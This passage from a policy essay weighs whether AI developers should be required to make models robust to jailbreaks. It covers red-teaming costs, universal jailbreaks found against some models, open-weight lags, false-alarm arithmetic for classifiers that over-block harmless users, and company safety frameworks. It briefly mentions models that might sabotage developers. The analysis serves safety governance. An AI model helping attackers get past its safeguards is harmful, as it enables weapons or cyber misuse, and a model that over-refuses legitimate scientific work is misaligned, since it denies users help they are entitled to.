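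Making a model more capable can weaken its safeguards. UK AISI points out that a capable model may understand a request in a language or code that a simpler monitor can't read. The developer then has to improve the monitor along with the model to keep the same level of protection.

However, some evidence suggests that greater capability may help developers build better safeguards. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, because they have more chance to notice the deception and a monitor has more to read. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Gleave, describes him as pessimistic about defences until recently and links his change of mind to the rise of reasoning models. But developers still have to build the safeguards. For example, OpenAI credited new training techniques when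 it reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If robustness comes mostly from investment, a rule that makes release depend on it could change what companies build, which strengthens the case for such a rule. Companies also can't assume that the problem will go away as their models improve, which is a common reply to this argument. The jailbreak-tax experiments suggest that the danger grows instead, because a more capable model keeps more of its ability when someone gets past the safeguards.

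Strong safeguards take time to build, however. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July. A developer starting now could copy some of this work, since much of it is public, but it probably couldn't match the leaders in the few weeks before a planned launch.

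### How the best models compare with the possible standards

No tested model is close to being free of jailbreaks. If the standard is instead that testers find no universal jailbreak after a stated amount of effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests that 1,500 fixed attacks are too few, and that some of the testing has to be done by people or software that can adapt their attacks.

Developers also can't yet demonstrate that a model meets the standard based on an attacker's budget. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical novice has up to $30,000. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking the two strongest models is $14,200, less than half that budget. The true cost may be far higher, but the test can't confirm it.

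Measuring the safeguards in hours of expert work leads to a similar conclusion. If an expert charged $300 an hour, seven hours would cost $2,100, and the novice could afford 100 hours. Finding a skilled person willing to help with a biological weapon would be much harder than paying one, and that person would lack the access that AISI's testers have. These obstacles give real protection, but measurements of the safeguards' strength don't include them.

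The published tests supply only some of the numbers a developer would need for a limit on remaining risk. They measure how often attacks succeed and how long experts take to jailbreak a model, but not how many dangerous people are trying, how quickly companies detect them, or how many would give up after a few refusals.

The tests show that developers can make jailbreaking much more expensive, and that some had done far more than others by July 2026. An attacker who gave up on Fable 5 that month could have turned to Grok 4.5 and used FAR.AI's tools to find a universal jailbreak for about $58.

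## The case against a strict requirement

A company that holds its model back may inconvenience its customers without making anyone safer if attackers can simply switch to a poorly defended model. Opponents of a strict requirement also argue that strict blocking mostly affects people who mean no harm, and that developers have bigger dangers to work on.

### When one developer holds back alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, rests on an argument about collective action:

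1. What matters to the public is the total risk from all developers' models.
2. If one developer waits for better safeguards and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that waits falls behind, and can then do less safety research and less for the public.
4. So one developer's restraint may fail to lower the total risk, and may even raise it.

Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In February 2026 it dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level.

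Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has defended the change. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than stop too. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because a company may become unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Anthropic gave biology as an example when it announced the new policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the laboratory evidence is too ambiguous to show that the risk is high.

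Strict commitments can also distort a company's judgment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions. This is a problem for any rule that lets a developer decide whether its own model is dangerous enough to hold back, but it is a weaker objection if someone else decides.

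How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on what attackers do next. Suppose that attackers with access to a model would do harm H, that a share s of them would switch to another model if they lost access, and that the other model would give them a fraction k of the help. If harm is proportional to help, holding the model back prevents

H × (1 − s × k)

If 80% of misusers would switch to another model that is 70% as helpful to them, holding the first model back still prevents 44% of the harm. It prevents no harm only if all of them switch and the other model is just as helpful. In July 2026 a hacker could easily switch to Grok 4.5, because FAR.AI's tools found jailbreaks for it cheaply. It is less clear how much the hacker would lose by switching, because FAR.AI measured how easily the safeguards broke, not how capable each model was once jailbroken.

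Reasoning about marginal risk becomes a problem when every developer does it at once. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that are equally easy to jailbreak, and attackers would use either one to do $10 billion of damage a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers will use the other and do the same damage. Each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, although withdrawing both models would prevent all of the damage.

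Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, fears this outcome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he predicts that pointing at competitors will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept. But they also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

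That last reply seems right. A law that binds every developer selling in a country removes much of the reason to fear that careful developers will fall behind. Anthropic partly agrees. It says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge every relevant developer's safety arguments.

The company also doesn't apply the argument to all its safeguards. Whatever its rivals do, it promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it was able to introduce this level of protection alone and "at reasonable costs". But it won't promise to meet alone the higher standard it recommends for the whole industry, under which even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

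The evidence so far fits this distinction. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests, and these two developers also make the strongest public models. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and still had a leading model afterward. A delay of several years would be different, and no company has tried one.

The collective-action argument is therefore a good reason for a company not to promise, on its own, to wait as long as it takes to meet a very demanding standard. But it doesn't justify rejecting a common rule or dropping protections that a company can sustain while its rivals do less.

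### How far behind open-weight models are

Even a common rule may not reach open-weight models, because people can keep running copies whatever the developer or its government later decides. The safeguards on recent open-weight models have done little to stop misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them.

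The title of a newsletter by Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, states the sceptical conclusion that arguing about who may use Anthropic's Mythos is pointless if anyone can soon download an equally capable model.

Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. They include the UK's AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), and its US counterpart, CAISI. The research group Epoch AI published an estimate of overall ability in May and lists its October estimate for hacking in *Open-weight models*. Sebastian Raschka made the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

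| Estimate | Ability compared | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall | About 3 months |

(CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, and the lags in the table are the times between their releases and its own.)

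These estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than overall, while the later figures from Epoch AI and Raschka suggest the reverse for newer models. The groups used different tests and models, so the difference may mean little. Even so, the overall figure of three months may not apply to every dangerous ability. There is less evidence on biology, though The Next Web says GLM-5.2 was "only a few months" behind there too.

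A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference between open and closed models on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the US and UK institutes jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks, each of which asked it to exploit a software flaw. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, which was running code of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

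Still, open-weight models are gaining abilities that attackers could use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, and the gap had narrowed by July 2026. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it resembled. Three months later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

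### What a lead of a few months is worth

Open-weight models trail the most capable closed models by six to seven months, which AISI describes as preparation time. Network defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can get the same ability without safeguards. If the gap persists, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability around the middle of 2027. A robustness requirement on hosted models protects this preparation time, because a universal jailbreak for Astra would let attackers use its hacking ability immediately.

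The extra months help only people who use them to improve their defenses. A hospital that takes a year to install a security update would gain nothing from a six-month lead. The Firefox result is discouraging even for careful users, because it means publishing a fix can help an attacker who acts before the update reaches them.

A few months probably help less in biology, because governments would need longer than that to stockpile treatments or to make every company that sells synthetic DNA screen its orders. But if open-weight models stay six months behind, attackers get access to each new dangerous ability without safeguards six months later than they otherwise would, and defenders get that extra time with every generation of models.

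The gap also limits how long a developer acting alone can usefully hold a model back. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and open-weight models match it in July. If the company releases it in March with stronger safeguards, those safeguards keep attackers from using its capabilities for about four months. If it waits until the following January, attackers will have had an equally capable model for half a year, and the company's customers will have lost a year's use of the company's model. So the marginal-risk argument is fairly weak against a delay of weeks but strong against a delay of years.

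This calculation leaves out the possibility that holding back a leading model would also slow the open-weight models behind it. Open-weight developers can train their models on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if the better model is available outside the company that made it. Nobody seems to have measured how much holding it back would slow them.

Open-weight developers sometimes delay releases too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. One delay by one company is little to base a policy on, but it counts against the assumption that a careful developer's rivals will never be careful.

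### Safeguards that survive a download

A requirement could cover open-weight models directly, but jailbreak resistance would be the wrong test for them because users can retrain them. Filtering the training data is more promising. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the filtering method used in one project, Deep Ignorance, multiple orders of magnitude better than earlier methods.

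The essay also explains why any such safeguard has a limit. Once retraining the filtered model costs more than training a similar model from scratch, an attacker will train a new one, so strengthening the safeguard further achieves nothing. The real limit may be lower, because most of a model's training data has no bearing on what the attacker wants. If a model cost $100 million to train and the missing knowledge made up a thousandth of its training, restoring that knowledge might cost around $100,000. (These figures are invented, and the cost might not scale proportionally.) A well-funded group could afford that, but the novice with $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could not.

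Filtering works better for some dangers than others. A developer can filter out much of virology and still have a model that writes good software, but it can't easily do the same for hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw in code also helps to exploit it. Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent, and the resulting model was also very good at finding exploits.

A strict requirement would probably prevent developers from publishing the weights of a model with serious hacking ability. That would be a heavy loss, because people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change, and some safety research needs access to the weights. Still, it seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights, which can't be undone, than before opening a hosted model to customers.

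If open-weight models became as capable as hosted ones, they would undermine even a modest requirement that applied only to hosted models, because attackers would have nothing to gain from a jailbreak. For now, open-weight models limit how much such a requirement can achieve and for how long.

### Blocking people who mean no harm

The second argument is that, under a strict enough standard, the harm of blocking innocent users outweighs the harm prevented. A developer can usually make a given classifier catch more harmful requests only by letting it block more harmless ones. Harmful requests are rare, so nearly all the users it blocks are innocent.

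Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them, or one in 100,000, come from people seeking help with a weapon. The company can choose between two settings. The looser one catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, the share of ordinary traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' newer classifier blocked. The stricter one catches 99% of harmful requests but blocks 1% of harmless ones.

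| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 95 | 5,000 | 98.1% |
| Stricter | 99 | 100,000 | 99.9% |

Even the looser setting is wrong about 98 times for every two times it is right. In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

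rt ÷ (rt + (1 − r)f)

When very few requests are harmful, only a small share of blocks are correct unless the filter also blocks very few harmless requests. For half of its blocks to be correct, the looser setting could wrongly block only about one in 105,000 harmless requests, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate.

A safeguard with a high proportion of false alarms can still be worth using. Nearly everyone who sets off an airport metal detector is carrying keys, for example. A safeguard should be judged by the harm each false alarm does and the value of each attack it stops. Moving to the stricter setting seems to do a lot of harm for each extra attack stopped, because it stops four more harmful requests a day but blocks 95,000 more harmless ones, or 23,750 for each additional harmful request stopped.

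If each wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, blocking each additional harmful request costs $23,750. That is worth paying if the request had a one in 40 million chance of leading to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. If the worst likely result is a $1 million theft, the chance would have to be above 2.4% to justify the cost. A classifier setting that makes sense for pathogens can therefore be wasteful for ordinary cybercrime.

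These sums make the stricter setting look better than it is. A dollar is too low a figure for the harm to a scientist whose project stalls, and a late vaccine can also lead to deaths. The four extra successes may also come mostly from clumsy requests, since someone with a good jailbreak might get past either setting. A rule that judged companies by how much they blocked would encourage them to treat blocking more requests as the same thing as resisting jailbreaks better, even though the two are different.

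The average also doesn't show that false alarms can affect some users heavily and others not at all. Suppose that 1% of the requests in the example, 100,000 a day, are about biology, and that all the false alarms are among them. The looser setting would block one biology request in 20, while the stricter one would block them all, which is close to what biologists complained about when Fable 5 launched.

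A classifier that wrongly blocks a network defender's legitimate work can also give an advantage to attackers, who may be using an open-weight model that refuses nothing. If a strict requirement makes the best hosted models useless for security work, defenders can't make good use of the preparation time that was one of the better reasons for the requirement.

### Better classifiers and exemptions

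One reply is that a developer with enough time can improve both sides of the trade-off at once, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their newer classifier.

A developer without enough time has to choose between making a model robust and letting it answer legitimate requests, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. A strict requirement shortly before a launch would push other companies towards similarly broad blocks, and some might be slower to narrow them afterwards. A regulator could reduce this problem by also limiting wrongly blocked requests, so that a company couldn't meet the robustness standard by blocking too much.

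The other reply is to exempt users the developer has vetted. Anthropic already includes exemptions for trusted users among the protections it promises to keep. If vetted scientists sent 80% of the biology requests in the example, and their requests were wrongly blocked at the same rate as everyone else's, exempting them would cut wrong blocks at the looser setting from 5,000 a day to 1,000.

The remaining 1,000 would affect people who are harder to vet, such as students, independent security researchers and scientists at institutions the company doesn't know, some of whom do valuable work. An exemption also helps only if the company grants it quickly, because a researcher responding to an outbreak or a network break-in can't wait a month for approval.

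False alarms are a strong objection to applying a strict standard to everything a model can do, but a much weaker objection to a standard limited to a few potentially catastrophic abilities, with exemptions that work.

### Larger dangers and limited effort

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has questioned whether jailbreaks deserve so much attention. He did so in *evhub's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic asked what the company should do differently. An OpenAI employee suggested that Anthropic remove a feature that customers liked for the control it gave them over the model, because it also made jailbreaks easier. OpenAI had already removed its own version, and the employee hoped every major developer would follow.

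Greenblatt disagreed, partly because he thought other measures would improve robustness more for the same cost. He also thought AI companies generally shouldn't put jailbreak robustness ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems. He leaned towards having companies offer the public a version of their models trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals, though he worried about the precedent this would set for much more powerful models.

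Behind this is an argument about priorities:

1. The gravest danger from AI is existential, meaning that it could lead to human extinction or something comparably permanent.
2. Companies have a limited supply of safety researchers, attention and willingness to accept costs.
3. Measures against jailbreaks use up some of that supply, and some of them make the larger danger harder to reduce.
4. So demanding more robustness may do little good overall, or even some harm.

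Greenblatt concedes much to the other side. He is sympathetic to the idea that an AI company's benefits should clearly exceed the harms it imposes on others, so that it could, for example, insure its activities. He thinks this standard probably requires robustness to jailbreaks once models become somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. Even at the time of the exchange, he thought protecting models against jailbreaks while giving researchers access to unrestricted ones would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

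He doubts that it makes sense to apply that standard only to the smaller danger. He estimates that most people would accept a total existential risk of about 0.25% or less, and he expects that companies would have to more or less shut down to get there, which they plainly don't intend to do. He is therefore fairly indifferent to demands that they behave responsibly about lesser harms, such as $30 billion a year in damage, especially where meeting those demands makes the existential risk worse.

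A harm of $30 billion a year is substantial, equivalent to a 3% chance each year of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. But extinction is so much worse that small changes in its probability can outweigh this harm. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $8 trillion, more than 260 years of such losses.

The comparison matters only if work on jailbreaks takes something away from work on larger risks. If a company could reduce jailbreaks without doing less about extinction, it should do both, however unequal the two risks are. The evidence on whether there is such a tradeoff is thin and mixed.

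Some of the evidence favours Greenblatt. Williams and Freund cite Karnofsky's account of how much effort it took to develop Anthropic's present protections and put them into practice. Karnofsky thinks the old policy made Anthropic's models more robust on the most dangerous subjects, but he isn't sure the result was worth the energy and priority it received. Classifiers have to work with products, customers and outside cloud services, so building them occupies people across a company, many of whom have other important work.

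Safeguards may also not slow a determined attacker much. Seven hours of expert work on a jailbreak is a small part of a project that takes months. If the most dangerous people already have some training, the added hours may stop few of them.

Hubinger didn't give his own view in the exchange. He had said at the start that he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Anthropic's side gave only a one-sentence answer, that the company kept the feature partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to attacks that used it. This doesn't address Greenblatt's point about priorities, but it does suggest that the choice between keeping the feature and protecting against attacks was less stark than it looked, because a better classifier could provide the protection without removing the feature.

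Other replies challenge the idea that jailbreaks and larger dangers are separate problems. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that they are closely connected, because a model that has learned to behave well in training may be pursuing some other objective, and a jailbreak shows its good behaviour failing when conditions change. Studying jailbreaks would then help researchers learn whether models have the aims their developers intended.

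That may claim too much for jailbreaks. A tricked model might simply have misjudged the request, as an honest pharmacist might fill a forged prescription. The practical overlap is easier to defend, because detectors that read a model's internal activity could help catch both a model that acts against its instructions and a user who misuses it. Karnofsky thinks some of what Anthropic learned about organising itself to meet the jailbreak target will be useful for other safeguards, and Greenblatt's exception for practice allows for much the same benefit.

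A robustness requirement also has to be weighed against other ways of preventing the same attacks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. If a government could enforce only one measure against biological weapons, screening might well be the better choice. But AI developers would pay for stronger classifiers, while DNA suppliers and health agencies would do most of the screening, so dropping the robustness requirement wouldn't automatically fund more of it.

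The argument from priorities, unlike the objections about rivals and false alarms, would count against even a modest requirement that bound every developer. But making that case takes evidence that robustness work greatly slows progress on larger risks, and nobody has supplied much. The argument is more persuasive against a very strict standard, because each gain in robustness is likely to take more effort than the last, and at some point an additional researcher would do more good working on something else.

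Greenblatt's concession about biological weapons also matters more now than when he made it, because Anthropic has since reported that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop one. By Greenblatt's reasoning, a developer with such a model should probably make it resistant to jailbreaks on that subject and give researchers a way to bypass the block.

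## What company policies and laws require

None of the main company policies or AI laws requires a model to be free of jailbreaks. Most require the developer to reduce the risk to an acceptable level but let the developer decide what that level is.

The policies share a basic design based on capability thresholds. The research group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies differ most on what happens when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

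### Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

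That policy effectively required robustness to jailbreaks. From October 2024, a model above the threshold had to pass intensive red-teaming before Anthropic could offer it to the general public, although Anthropic itself judged whether the model had passed. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, access controls and monitoring were enough. When Anthropic revised its rules on model theft in May 2025, it explained that its biological and chemical weapons scenario involved many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

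In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, mainly because it no longer wanted to bind itself to a standard its rivals might ignore. Since then, its policy has had one list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another of what it recommends to the whole industry. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and intelligence about attackers. Its broader recommendation to the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals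 and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. That will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

The two adverbs in that phrase weaken it considerably, because a jailbreak isn't reliable if it works once in fifty attempts, or sustained if the developer fixes it the next day. A company could therefore meet the recommendation even if testers kept finding universal jailbreaks, as long as it noticed and fixed them quickly. That seems reasonable for misuse that takes a long time, such as growing a pathogen, provided the company does notice the jailbreaks. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but doesn't guarantee it because attackers keep adapting.

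At the higher threshold, a model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that even a team of attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. For its own part, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more subjects, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely attacks. The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is therefore wider at this threshold than at the lower one.

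Neither list has a threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. The other two thresholds concern models that might sabotage their developers and models that can automate research. These thresholds therefore don't require Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Anthropic chose to build them for other reasons, and the policy wouldn't stop it from loosening them.

The research threshold comes with an unusual target for jailbreak testing. Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. That would be a real achievement, but the target measures the testers' skill, so a company could meet it with skilled testers and weak safeguards.

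### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay, both tied to what other companies are doing.

The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its protections match theirs.

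Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor introduces a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and no more costly to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means that a model has reached the threshold for automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Skill with pathogens doesn't count, so neither promise to delay would apply to a model that could help a novice make a weapon and that anyone could jailbreak in ten minutes, unless it also met the threshold.

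The promises also leave out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are being safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover, and since April 2026 its policy has explicitly allowed this, though any company can pause without a policy that says so.

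The plan to maintain the present protections against chemical and biological misuse remains unconditional. This sets a useful minimum, since a company that meant to cut those protections would have to change a public document first.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, are told afterwards. They have to approve the decision only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval in that case is sensible because that argument is the easiest one to abuse.

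Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

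### OpenAI's three ways to justify a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have sufficient safeguards during development.

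| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse thresholds | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training; replacing rare experts in designing new ones | High: meaningful help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, or removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. Critical: enabling new biological threats, or attacks on many well-defended systems |
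| Safeguards required | At least as strong as those it already has | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk |
| Jailbreaks | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | Resistance is one of three acceptable arguments |
| What the company holds back | Nothing automatically because of misuse; delays depend on rivals | High: release. Critical: development too |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with expert advice |
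| Exceptions | Trusted users can bypass classifiers | Trusted users can have more access; OpenAI can lower safeguards if a rival has |

OpenAI tracks a danger under this framework only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. This is much the same reasoning as the argument that some repairs come too late. It doesn't follow, though, that OpenAI requires jailbreak resistance. For each plausible way that a malicious user could cause severe harm, the company needs to establish at least one of these claims:

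- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company can stop or catch misusers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model won't misuse it in the way that OpenAI fears.

A model that is easy to jailbreak might therefore qualify for release if OpenAI offered it only to vetted laboratories, or if monitoring worked well enough. That makes sense for a policy about total risk, since a jailbreak does little harm if nobody dangerous can use it. But it should be much harder to show that monitoring works well enough against hacking than against biological misuse, because an attack on a network can be over within hours.

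OpenAI also lists ways to test each claim, though it describes the whole list as illustrative. For robustness, it suggests measuring how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how common jailbreaks have been in earlier releases, and how models perform in public bounties. For monitoring, one measure is how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. The process calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figures.

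*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critical commentary, approves of the direction of the misuse safeguards but calls the High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism is fair, because two honest people could read the framework, look at a model that testers jailbroke in seven hours, and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word.

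OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

The framework's strictest requirement for Critical models is that OpenAI halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. By August 2026, when Astra may have reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. A few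 weeks later OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

### If a rival lowers its safeguards

Anthropic's promises get stricter if its competitors are careful. OpenAI, by contrast, may reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

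The last condition may be easy to meet. FAR.AI's tools found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, so a safeguard that cost $100 to break would be more protective than Grok's. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main constraint, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

 The public acknowledgement may restrain the company more, because no developer wants to announce that it has weakened its protection against biological weapons.

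### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0, from September 2025, was organised around "critical capability levels". One level covered models that give attackers with low to moderate resources enough help with weapons to add severe expected harm. When a model reached any critical capability level, the company had to write a safety case, and could make the model generally available only after an internal governance body had found the case adequate. The evidence included tests of how well the safeguards resisted attack. This is close to the method that Clymer and colleagues worked out, except that Google DeepMind published no figure for T, the limit on risk.

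Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its thresholds on outcomes. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta had described, the company would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not enough to bring the catastrophe about, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. The framework focused more on what a model could do than on jailbreaks, which suited Meta because it was then publishing its models' weights.

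Unlike the other policies, the one that xAI, now SpaceXAI, published in August 2025 sets a numerical limit. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Anyone can check a figure like that, which isn't possible with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". However, a 5% failure rate isn't low if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 14 of them would give about an even chance of at least one answer. The result also depends on which attacks the tester uses. FAR.AI's later success against Grok 4.5 shows that a numerical limit offers little protection if the company picks the test, though it doesn't prove that the company missed its target, since the requests and attacks were different.

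### How outsiders have graded the policies

In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' risk management and gave no company a good score. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Those scores are now old, and Anthropic's was for a policy that still contained the promise to pause. But the Future of Life Institute found some of the same gaps in its summer 2026 index.

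Grades like these assess only what companies write down, and a company can follow a good policy badly. Anthropic has at least published some of its own lapses. In its first year under the policy, it finished one set of evaluations three days late and, in others, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. They were small, but outsiders would have had trouble finding them.

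### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. Providers must test these models adversarially and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

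The code's safety chapter comes closer to requiring robustness than any of the American laws do. Signatories agree to implement safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Again, "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, but here someone outside the company can dispute its judgment. According to CIO Dive, the code calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review, and the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

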